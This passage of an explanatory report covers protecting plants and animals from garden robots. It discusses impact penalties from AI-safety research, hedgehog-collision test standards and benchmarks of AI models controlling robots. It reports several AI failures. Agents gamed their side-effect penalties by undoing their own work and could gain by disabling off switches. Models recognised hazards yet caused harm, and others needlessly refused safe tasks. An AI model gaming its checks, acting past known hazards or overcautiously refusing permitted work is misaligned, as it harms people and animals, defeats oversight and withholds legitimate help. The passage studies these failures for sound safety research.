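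They could also require makers to deal with risks to animals in the same order as risks to people: remove the hazard by design, then add protective devices, and only then warn the user. To protect hedgehogs, a maker would first prevent the mower from running at night, then improve its sensors, and finally print advice in the manual. At present, national animal welfare law places much of the legal duty towards wild animals on the owner, and Berger's case against night mowing is based on that law.

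## Penalising side effects in the robot's objective

A written rule protects only the plants and animals that its author thought of. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. To make protection more general, researchers in this field have tried subtracting an impact penalty from the reward, so that a robot loses points for changing its surroundings even if nobody foresaw the change.

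Suppose a weeding robot earns 1 point for each weed it removes and loses 0.01 points for each second it takes. If going around a cowslip would take five seconds longer than going over it, the robot will flatten the cowslip, because nothing in its reward depends on cowslips. The designer could add a penalty for damaging cowslips, but would then need others for toads, seed trays and everything else in the garden that the robot shouldn't damage.

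### The general form

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the proposed penalties in one form:

Reward = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, including where the robot is and which plants are alive. R_spec is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline, b_t, is the state that s_t is compared with, often the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The deviation, d, measures how far s_t is from b_t. λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of deviation, and is zero or more.

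In the cowslip example, suppose that killing any plant is a deviation of 0.3 and that λ is 1. The robot loses 0.05 points for the extra time if it drives round the cowslip and 0.3 points if it drives over it, so it goes round. It also loses 0.3 points for killing a weed but gains 1 point for doing so, so it still weeds. The penalty is the same for both plants, and it protects the cowslip only because the robot gains so little by crushing it.

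A penalty on irreversible acts is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. A ban would stop it from breaking the eggs, however much its owner wanted the omelette, and it would also stop a garden robot from weeding.

### Choosing the baseline

Most proposals use one of three baselines, and each can encourage some unwanted behaviour.

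| Baseline | State used for comparison | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The garden when the robot started work | Stopping the owner from picking lettuces |
| Inaction | The garden as it would be if the robot had never moved | Reversing the job after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The garden as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action | Leaving an earlier mistake uncorrected |

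Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem with using the starting state as the baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. The program was rewarded for reaching a certain square, which had nothing to do with the sushi moving towards a diner on a conveyor belt. With their own measure of deviation and the starting state as baseline, the program took the sushi off the belt, because it would have been penalised for the irreversible loss if the diner had eaten it. A garden robot with the same penalty could likewise stop a harvested lettuce from reaching the kitchen.

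The inaction baseline solves this problem, since the diner eats the sushi whether or not the program acts. But in a second test, the program earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. In the baseline the vase was broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the program lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

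*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the program is penalised once for a change and gains nothing by reversing it later. On its own, this comparison misses delayed harm. If a robot sprays a slow-acting herbicide on a rose, the rose still looks healthy one step later, and by the time it wilts, it would do so even if the robot did nothing. The program therefore has to simulate the future twice, once from the state after spraying and once from the state without spraying, and compare the two.

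### Three measures of deviation

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one. A weeding robot would receive the full penalty for killing its first weed and no further penalty for any plant it killed afterwards, including lettuces.

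**Relative reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

d(s_t, b_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in the set S, which has |S| states. R(x; s) measures how easily the robot can reach s from x. It is 0 if the robot can never get there and 1 if it is already there. For other reachable states, the designer can let R shrink with the number of steps or set it to 1. The "max" makes the penalty count only losses of reachability.

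In one test, the program could push a box sideways or take a shorter route that pushed it permanently into a corner. The program couldn't return to the exact starting state after either push, so the simplest measure gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the program took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised the corner more, because a box there rules out many more future states than a box beside a wall, so the program pushed the box sideways.

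**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner and colleagues measure how an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the robot could expect on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is divided by the robot's total ability to pursue these goals, then multiplied by λ. The goals can be random, because breaking things tends to make many different goals harder. In one test, five random goals were enough.

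Turner and colleagues' method passed all five of their small tests when the program could plan ahead with a perfect model of its world. The 2018 version of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, failed two of them, one with the vase and one where the program could disable its own off switch. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the comparison is better evidence about those two choices than about random goals.

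**The future-task method.** In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reason that side effects matter because the owner may later want the robot to do something else in the same place. The robot therefore draws a possible future task at random and earns more extra reward the faster it could complete that task. To prevent interference, the method compares the robot with an imaginary copy that followed the baseline. If the robot needs n steps and the copy needs m, the extra reward in a predictable world is proportional to γ^max(n, m), where γ is slightly below 1. The robot therefore gains nothing by preserving a task that the copy could not have completed.

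In a predictable world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so it is better seen as a justification for that measure than as an alternative to it. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per run in the 2020 tests.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins and 2 boxes | Coins and 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
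| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The tests with coins are the closest to weeding because the task itself is irreversible. A coin disappears when the program collects it. A program that earned extra reward for being able to return to the start lost that reward with the first coin, and then did no better at keeping boxes away from walls than a program with no extra reward. The future-task method avoided this, but the exact calculation failed with only three boxes. A bed of 100 plants, each alive or dead, has 2^100 configurations, so a garden robot would have to rely on estimates. In the tests with three boxes, estimates still allowed about one bad push per run.

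### SafeLife, a simulated weeding task

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, set on a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. In one task, the program earns a point for each red cell it removes. Fragile green cells grow among the red ones, but they don't affect the reward. The task resembles weeding, with the red cells as weeds and the green ones as wildflowers.

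Programs trained without a penalty did a lot of damage to the green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley then added a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. A λ of 1 gave the best compromise, though the damage was still considerable, and at higher values the programs tended to do nothing. The penalty worked much worse in levels where new cells appeared by themselves. It encouraged the programs there to destroy the sources of new cells, since that kept the grid closer to its starting state.

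SafeLife also tests whether a program can distinguish lasting damage from damage that repairs itself. The program has to cross the grid through either a yellow pattern that regrows or a green one that doesn't, much as a mower might have to cross either grass or orchids. Even mild penalties almost completely prevented programs from finding the exit and didn't make them any safer.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) had more success with attainable utility preservation. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from pictures of the grid. The table compares their results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

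| SafeLife task | Side effects that remained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The method did worst at removing red cells, the task most like weeding. The simple starting-state penalty caused less damage there, although it earned less reward. That penalty had an advantage because, unlike in a real flower bed, nothing in the task changed unless the program disturbed it.

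Turner and colleagues point out that their method can make serious mistakes while it learns, and each program trained for five million steps or more. In a simulator, every dead cell comes back at the start of the next run. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens without such resets. As a simulated robot arm worked closer to the edge of a table, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. With resets, or with a shelf below the edge to catch the object, the share stayed at zero. Programs designed for safe learning also got stuck in the study's simpler navigation test. A garden robot should therefore do its trial-and-error learning in a simulator, where dead plants can be restored.

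Some programs learn to recognise irreversible changes from recordings by estimating whether two successive observations are in the right order, on the theory that an irreversible change looks wrong when played backwards. In the same paper, Shaik and Venkataraman note that this method fails for anything at rest, because two identical pictures of a dead toad look the same in either order, and so do two of a sleeping toad.

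### Three weeds and a lettuce

To see what relative reachability measures, suppose a flower bed holds three weeds and one lettuce, each alive or dead, and dead plants stay dead. Ignoring the robot's position, the bed has 2^4 = 16 possible configurations. If we count every state the robot could ever reach as 1, the total is 16 while all four plants are alive, and each death halves it.

| Plants killed | Configurations still reachable | Total deviation | Added by the latest death |
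|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

Killing the first plant gives a deviation of 0.5, whether it is a weed or the lettuce. Once the weeds are gone, killing the lettuce adds only 1/16, the smallest increase of all, although the lettuce is by then the only plant left in the bed. A robot that plans the whole job has no reason to leave the lettuce until last. If it kills the lettuce first, each weed then adds half as much as it otherwise would, and the total is again only 1/16 higher than for the weeds alone.

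Suppose the robot earns 1 point per weed and can save 0.1 points by driving over the lettuce on its way home. It will spare the lettuce only if λ/16 is more than 0.1, so λ has to be above 1.6. It will weed the bed only if 0.875λ is less than the 3 points it earns for three weeds, so λ has to be below about 3.4. Any λ between these limits meets both conditions. With five weeds and a lettuce, no value does, because λ would have to be above 6.4 to protect the lettuce and below about 5.2 for the robot to weed at all.

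This measure has two separate faults. The penalty falls because the measure counts configurations of the whole bed, and weeds and lettuce are treated equally because every configuration has the same weight. Changing what the robot counts fixes the first fault, and changing how much weight each item gets fixes the second.

| What the robot counts | Killing a weed first | Killing the lettuce first | Killing the lettuce last |
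|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 configurations equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| The survival of each plant equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the bed the owner wants, with the lettuce alive and the weeds dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An owner would choose the last row. Krakovna and colleagues proposed such weights in 2018 and suggested learning them from people. Attainable utility preservation can achieve something similar if the designer replaces the random goals with relevant ones, such as harvesting lettuces.

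The penalty was supposed to spare the designer from listing what matters, but the weights require such a list. Somebody has to tell the robot that the owner wants the lettuce, and the classifier has to recognise it. If the classifier labels the lettuce as a weed, the robot will expect a deviation of 0 and cut it. A self-sown orchid that nobody included in the desired bed would also have no protection. To keep sparing unnamed plants by default, the designer would have to give a high weight to everything except the weeds the owner has named.

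### Turning blades, open gates and growing plants

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should be safe and that doing nothing is often unsafe. Their example is a car on a highway, but the same problem applies to a robot mower. If "doing nothing" means sending no new commands, the mower keeps moving with its blades turning and hits a hedgehog in its path. The injury is then part of the baseline, so the robot isn't penalised for causing it.

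A mower's designer can answer this objection more easily than a carmaker can, by defining "doing nothing" as braking and cutting power to the blades. For a sprayer it would mean closing the valve, and for a laser, turning off the beam. The definition also has to cover the time the machine takes to stop.

The second objection is that the robot may undo its own work. A robot can't revive a weed it has hoed, so the risk is greater for robots whose work is reversible. Suppose a robot earns a point for each live slug it removes from a bed. Under the inaction baseline, a bed without slugs counts as a deviation, so the robot could collect its points and then put the slugs back to reduce its penalty.

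The stepwise baseline prevents this, but it also removes the robot's incentive to make useful corrections. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, so that the wind knocks over a vase. In a garden, the robot might open a gate and let in rabbits. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted damage when it opens the gate. The baseline then includes the rabbits eating the lettuces, so the robot gets no reward for closing the gate.

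For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start. The designer could then prevent the slug problem by rewarding the robot for as long as the bed stays free of slugs. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to outweigh new side effects, and that it gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest a diagram of causes and effects instead. The robot would not undo the effects of completing the task, such as a bed without slugs, but could reverse anything it did only as a means to that end, such as opening a gate. For a household robot with a few fixed tasks, a designer could probably draw such a diagram by hand.

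Growth and weather cause a third problem. If the baseline is the starting state, a week of growth would count as a much larger change than the loss of one seedling. The inaction baseline avoids this only if the robot can predict how the garden would have grown if it had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment any movement can lead to a very different future, so a penalty on all differences would either stop the robot from moving or be too weak to prevent real harm.

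Comparing a robot's effects with those of inaction can also set a very low standard. The unweeded part of the Finnish beet field had so few visible beets that a robot could destroy more than half the beets in the part it weeded and still show no loss by comparison.

One reply is to describe the garden more coarsely, so that the robot compares which plants are alive and ignores the positions of their leaves. Another is to compare probabilities instead of single predicted futures. A robot might estimate that a lettuce has a 95 per cent chance of being alive next week if the robot stays away and 90 per cent if it hoes nearby. Rain and slugs affect both figures, so the hoeing accounts for most of the difference. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that worked this way, but the approach seems well suited to a garden, where the number of plants is limited and the robot can check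 its estimates a week later.

### Small doses and unplanned benefits

Penalising the amount of change can increase harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine a program that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The program may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

A sprayer could make the same mistake. Suppose it can kill a weed with 20 millilitres of a product that breaks down within days or with 2 millilitres of one that stays in the soil for months. If the penalty depends on volume, the robot will choose the second product at any λ above zero, unless λ is so high that it stops spraying. A penalty on the area of ground affected would favour a laser over a hoe, even where the laser could kill ladybirds on the weeds.

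The remedy is to weight each change by the harm it does, which again requires someone to specify values. This is manageable for herbicides, because the designer can look up how long each product persists and which animals it harms, but the harm from disturbing a nest is harder to quantify.

Some side effects are good, such as when a hoe breaks a crust on the soil, which can help seedlings emerge. Relative reachability doesn't penalise this, because it counts only losses, but attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a program that disables its own off switch gains ability, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. For a mower, a physical stop button that cuts the power is a simpler safeguard, so its designer could reasonably penalise only losses.

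### Setting λ

The penalty prevents little harm if λ is too low, and the robot does nothing if λ is too high. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests, programs with a λ above 1 never reached the goal. In SafeLife, raising λ's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the program more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

Designers commonly start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ may be so narrow that a designer misses it, and the robot goes straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In the bed with five weeds, no value of λ was useful. A designer should therefore check the measure of deviation before tuning λ.

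Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the program works. Their penalty has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but it uses scores from several independent evaluators, such as smaller AI models, instead of the robot's ability to pursue goals. After each action, λ changes according to this rule:

New λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

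The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10 per cent in a text adventure game, the program committed ethical violations at a rate of 10.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without the penalty. It scored 49, compared with 54 without the penalty and 35 when it always chose the safest action.

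Under this rule, the robot becomes more careful after causing irreversible harm, but only temporarily. With α at 1 per cent and η at 0.1, one dead lettuce raises λ by 0.099, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.001, so λ is back where it was after 99 harmless actions. That may suit a farmer who accepts losing one lettuce in a hundred, but not an owner with one old rose. The robot also has to detect the loss, and a mower that fails to detect a hedgehog will often fail to detect that it has injured one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

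Telling the robot what its earlier actions caused may help more than penalising it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that do each other favours in software projects, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. An explicit penalty made the agents safer, partly by making them help less. Automatic reports of the errors they had caused reduced harmful favours from 43.9 to 25.5 per cent, or to 20.7 per cent when the reports identified the code responsible, while the agents granted more favours overall. A weeding robot could get similar feedback by photographing the bed after each pass and linking every missing lettuce to a particular cut. This would not restore the lettuces already lost, but it might protect the rest of the row.

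### Learning the penalty from people

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a robot that learns from people which side effects they mind. It can ask a person to approve an action, choose the safer of two, demonstrate a safe one, or watch it work and correct it. It can also track where the person looks. From this feedback, it predicts whether an action will cause no harm, mild harm or severe harm, and sets a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 respectively.

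The robot saves effort by grouping similar situations and asking more questions about the groups where answers have proved its predictions wrong. It chooses the type of question based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the question requires from the person, and how likely the person is to answer. Anand and Saisubramanian report that the robot learned efficiently in four simulated settings, but they assumed that people answer immediately and correctly.

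The type of question a robot with a blade asks also affects safety. The robot can ask for approval before it acts, but a correction prevents harm only if the owner is watching and steps in before the blade reaches the plant. In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, the robot initially assumes that none of its actions cause side effects, which is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous in a garden. A garden robot should instead start by assuming that cutting any unfamiliar plant is severe harm, then lower the penalty based on the owner's answers.

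The state of a garden gives some evidence of what its owner wants. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work that inferred preferences from the state of a room, reasoning that if a vase is still intact, people must have taken care not to break it. Similarly, a cane or a label beside a seedling is good evidence that somebody wants it. But the reasoning is weaker outdoors, because weeds survive in gardens even when nobody wants them.

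Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask a person when the penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. This makes λ less critical, because setting the limit too low leads to unnecessary questions rather than a robot that refuses to work. Designers would probably have to build in the rule for asking, though. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers trained small AI agents on examples of actions to avoid, and none of the trained versions learned to ask when an instruction was ambiguous.

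No garden robot is known to use an impact penalty. The experiments used grid worlds, physics simulators, text games and software projects, and none involved a living plant or animal. The weeding robots described earlier mostly follow a fixed rule or act on a classifier's result, so they have no learned objective to subtract a penalty from. A penalty would be easiest to add to the software that plans the robot's route. A mower's planner could penalise routes that cross unmown flowers or pass close to a nest the owner has marked, and the mower would then take a longer way round without learning by trial and error.

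## How to test a robot for caution

An owner can't tell whether a finished robot is careful from a threshold, rule or penalty in its software, so somebody has to test the robot. For mowers, Rasmussen and colleagues proposed a standard test in December 2023, when they published their second series of collision tests with dead hedgehogs. The standard test would use dummies instead of carcasses, and each mower model would pass or fail.

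### The proposed hedgehog test

The mower starts 3 metres from a hedgehog dummy, on a coconut mat laid over concrete, and drives straight at it while two cameras record. One dummy, representing a newly independent young hedgehog, is 7 centimetres tall and weighs less than 400 grams. The other, representing an adult, is at least 10 centimetres tall and weighs more than 600 grams. Each dummy faces the mower in 20 trials, points to its right in 20 and to its left in 20, for a total of 120 trials per mower.

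The result depends on the worst damage category in any trial, from 0 (no contact) to 4 (a wound from the blades).

| Worst category in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | The mower can carry a "safe" label |
| 3 | No label |
| 4 | The mower fails |

Withholding the label for category 3 is sensible, because a mower that drives onto one hedgehog without cutting it may cut the next. In the 2020 collisions, excluding those with the smallest juveniles, mowers drove onto a hedgehog 73 times and wounded it in 45 of those cases.

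Rasmussen and colleagues left out curled-up hedgehogs because a rigid dummy can't imitate them well. They also left out hedgehogs facing away from the mower, since the planned dummy has no head and looks the same from both ends. They kept the two sideways positions because the odds of injury in those positions were about twice those for a hedgehog lying on its side, although that difference could be due to chance.

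The test has no dummy for juveniles under 200 grams, most of which fitted under the raised blades in the 2020 collisions. A third dummy, tested at the lowest cutting setting, would show whether lower blades are more dangerous for them.

In late 2023 the dummy was still under development. The researchers planned to publish instructions for 3D printing it so that mower makers and laboratories could all use the same one. They warned that an unrealistic dummy could lead makers to change their mowers in ways that harm real hedgehogs.

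### Why 60 trials?

With only about ten collisions per model, Rasmussen and colleagues could not estimate any one mower's risk precisely. They used a simulation to find out how many trials would be enough.

The researchers first used real collisions to estimate an injury probability for each of 15 mower models, along with the effects of the hedgehog's height and position. A program then simulated collisions, each with a random height and position. It produced 250 data sets each for 25, 50, 75, 100 and 150 trials per mower. From every set, the researchers estimated each mower's injury probability and its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. On average, the intervals narrowed much more slowly beyond 50 trials, so the researchers recommended at least 50 and chose 60 to allow 20 in each position.

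The slowdown is a weak reason for stopping at 50 trials, because it happens with any mower and there is no sharp change at 50. The width of the interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. For a mower that injures half the hedgehogs it hits, the estimate is accurate to about 20 percentage points either way after 25 trials, 14 after 50, 10 after 100 and 8 after 150. The right number of trials depends on how small a risk the test needs to detect.

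The simulation also left out four mowers, including Gardena's Sileno Life and STIHL's iMOW 7, because they had caused no injuries or almost none and the statistical method could not estimate their risk. Yet mowers like these are the most likely to earn the label. The simulation therefore shows how many trials are needed to measure a dangerous mower's risk, but not how many are needed to show that a mower is safe.

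### What a clean result proves

If a mower harms the dummy with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

Highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials this gives 4.9 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

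| Clean trials | Highest compatible rate | Chance that a mower with a true rate of 1% gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one position, one size) | 13.9% | 82% |
| 60 (one size) | 4.9% | 55% |
| 120 (both sizes) | 2.5% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The row for 120 trials applies only to the average risk across the two dummy sizes. Risk changed with height in the collisions, so the 60 trials with the small dummy are the most informative about young hedgehogs.

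A clean result is compatible with a true harm rate of anywhere from zero to 4.9 per cent of the hedgehogs a mower hits. At the highest rate, a mower that hit 20 hedgehogs in a season would harm about one of them. For the label, "harm" includes category 3. If mowers still wounded the hedgehog in about six out of ten cases when they drove onto it, as in 2020, the highest compatible rate for wounds alone would be about 3 per cent.

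Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. That is a lot for a university team with a few borrowed mowers, but a company that sells a model across Europe could manage it, especially with a rig that puts the dummy back automatically.

The calculation assumes that the trials represent the encounters a mower will have in gardens. If the mower's sensor works on a dry mat but fails in long wet grass, even 3,000 trials on the mat will not reveal the problem. Part of any large test should therefore take place on different lawns, with several mowers of the same model, including worn ones.

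Retesting could also weaken the label. A mower with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of passing all 120 trials. If its maker could take the test three times and submit only the best result, the chance of getting the label would rise to 66 per cent. The rules should therefore count every attempt. They should also require a new test when an update changes how the mower detects or avoids obstacles.

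### What the mower standard tests now

Rasmussen and colleagues want other researchers to try out and validate their test. They then want it added to EN 50636-2-107, the European safety standard for robotic mowers published by CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization). A label would then help buyers choose a safer model.

It is unclear whether CENELEC has since adopted the hedgehog proposal. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/FprA4:2026* (2026), a draft amendment on obstruction sensors, was being prepared for a vote in January 2026. The version sent out for comment dates from August 2023, four months before the proposal, so it doesn't show whether CENELEC adopted it.

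CENELEC has added new foot probes to its mower tests before. *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018) introduced an extra one for children. *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020) then added one for the foot of a kneeling child, which testers use while the mower is running by itself, whereas the tests for an adult and a standing child use a stationary mower. Countries had three years from the approval of the kneeling-child test to withdraw conflicting standards, so a hedgehog test could also take years to reach every new mower.

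The standard's scope, as set out in the 2018 amendment, excludes environmental hazards other than noise. If CENELEC treats harm to wild animals as an environmental hazard, it will have to widen the scope before adding a hedgehog test, which it did not have to do for the child tests.

The existing force limits suit people better than hedgehogs. The 2021 amendment, published in Slovenia by the national standards body SIST (2021), lets a mower push against an obstacle with up to 260 newtons in the first half second and 130 newtons after that. A 400-gram hedgehog weighs about 4 newtons, so unless something holds it in place, it will slide across the grass before it resists with even a tenth of the permitted force. The limit doesn't require makers to fit more sensitive sensors, though the collision tests suggest that many do.

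Once an obstruction sensor triggers, the wheels must stop before the blades can reach the obstacle. The time allowed is D/v, where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point the blades can reach, and v is the mower's speed. If D is 15 centimetres and the mower moves at 38 centimetres per second, it has about 0.4 seconds. Stopping in that time protects a hedgehog well if the sensor triggers. If the mower rides up over the animal instead, the lift sensor has to stop the blades within 2 seconds, during which a mower still moving at the same speed would travel 76 centimetres.

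If the maker relies on non-contact sensors to slow the mower before a collision, the standard also tests them with a cylinder 7 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres tall. The cylinder must match the background in colour and the surrounding air in temperature, so a camera can't pass just by finding a bright or warm object. But the cylinder is nearly six times as tall as the small hedgehog dummy, so a sensor that scans above the grass could detect it every time and never detect a hedgehog.

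### A barrel in place of a person

Tests for autonomous farm machines concentrate on people. The 2015 draft of an international standard used a barrel-shaped object to represent the head and torso of someone sitting in a field. *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines* (Steen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2016) showed how unreliable such a test could be for machines that use cameras.

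Researchers trained a neural network to detect the barrel, using 437 pictures taken from five short phone videos. In recordings from row crops, it detected the barrel on all 14 approaches, at an average distance of nearly 15 metres. In tall grass, it did so on all eight approaches, at about 6 metres. It did not detect the people in the same recordings, because it had been trained only on the barrel.

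Steen and colleagues built that detector to make a point about the draft, and no maker would sell it. A barrel is a reasonable substitute for a person when the sensor measures distance and shape, as a laser scanner does. But a detector that uses a camera can also learn the barrel's colour and texture, which are unlike a person's. A detector could learn the look of a hedgehog dummy in the same way if every laboratory used one published design and makers trained their detectors on it.

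The draft also required a success rate of 99.99 per cent but did not make clear how to measure it. By the formula above, 14 successes in 14 approaches are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19 per cent. Showing a failure rate below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

The current standard, EN ISO 18497-2, gives principles for designing obstacle protection but doesn't cover detailed requirements for checking it (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2024). The principles apply only to hazards that a risk assessment finds significant. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) reports that a working group at VDMA, a German engineering association, was focusing on people and was still deciding what farm test objects should look like and how accurately sensors should detect them.

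Researchers have built more realistic tests. *FieldSAFE* (2017) presents recordings from about two hours of mowing in a Danish field where the team had placed adult and child mannequins, rocks and barrels. Four people also walked across the tractor's path, and at times sat or lay down. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* describes a moving test stand for checking whether farm robots detect people, and *REDA* describes a method for testing person detection in changing outdoor conditions. Testers could adapt both for animals, although a young hare in tall grass is much harder to detect than a standing adult.

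### Seeing a hazard and carrying on

The obstacle tests above mostly check whether a machine detects an object. But a robot can also recognise a hazard and go ahead anyway. Recent tests of household robots controlled by general AI models have studied this failure closely.

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, had AI models control a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. The researchers also showed the models the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. Ten of the twelve models that could answer in words judged more than 87 per cent of the instructions risky. When they controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70 per cent of cases. Across all twelve, the models refused in 27 per cent of cases, failed at the task in 35 per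 cent and caused harm in 37 per cent.

A low rate of harm was often a sign of clumsiness. One model, Qwen3-VL-235B, caused harm in only 3 per cent of cases, but it failed at the task in 94 per cent. Another, built to control robots, caused harm in 19 per cent of cases as released and 35 per cent after the researchers trained it on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks. The training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. To tell caution from clumsiness, Chang and colleagues added 12 safe scenes that called for the same kinds of movement.

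They also sorted the harmful cases by what had gone wrong, using the short notes each model wrote about its actions.

| What the notes showed | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|
| No mention of the victim or the hazard | 49% |
| The victim or hazard mentioned, but no sign of seeing a danger | 26% |
| A danger recognised, but the model went ahead | 16% |
| The victim or hazard described wrongly | 9% |

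These shares are rough because the models wrote each note after choosing the action, so a note may omit a cat that the model had detected. Sorting the failures is still useful because they need different remedies. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings reduced harm from 37 to 30 per cent, which better cameras would not have done.

The models were worst at delayed harm. When asked to put medicine or cleaner near food, or within reach of a baby or kitten, they caused harm in 61 per cent of cases and mentioned the hazard in only 8 per cent. A gardening robot might similarly avoid spraying a toad but leave a residual herbicide where the owner is about to sow flowers.

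*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot act, refuse, ask a question, continue under stated precautions, recover from a mistake or call a person. The test separately scores the robot's choice, its explanation of the risk and its proposed action. A robot may recover by itself only if its mistake has caused no irreversible harm and it has a workable remedy. For example, a weeding robot might set upright a flowerpot it had knocked over, but it would have to call the owner if it had cut through a rose.

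Cui and colleagues count needless caution as an error. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on single pictures, got 56 per cent of the tasks entirely right, but it also restricted or refused 49 per cent of the safe ones. Extra safety training made a small model stop approving multi-step tasks that needed intervention or precautions, but also raised the model's rate of needless caution on safe multi-step tasks from 47 to 72 per cent. A garden robot trained this way might avoid damaging orchids but also refuse to pull most weeds. The models only gave written answers about computer-generated scenes, so the test doesn't show what they would do with a tool.

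Tests on real robots point the same way but are much smaller. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot arm in 15 hazardous trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed the harm in four. In the other 11 it failed or made no real attempt, so counting only completed harm would have made it look safe in 73 per cent of trials. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares five unsafe tasks in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, and concludes that a model's refusals in text don't carry over to robot control.

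*HazardArena* (2026) has a good rule for scoring such cases. It pairs each unsafe scene with a safe twin, and it counts a low rate of harm as refusal only if the robot also showed little sign of starting the task. For example, a mower that drives at a hedgehog but gets stuck before reaching it should not be scored as having refused.

### A proposal for a field test

The hedgehog test covers one animal and one kind of machine. The wider test below draws on the tests above, but it is a proposal and has not been tried. It has a flower bed for weeding robots and a lawn for mowers.

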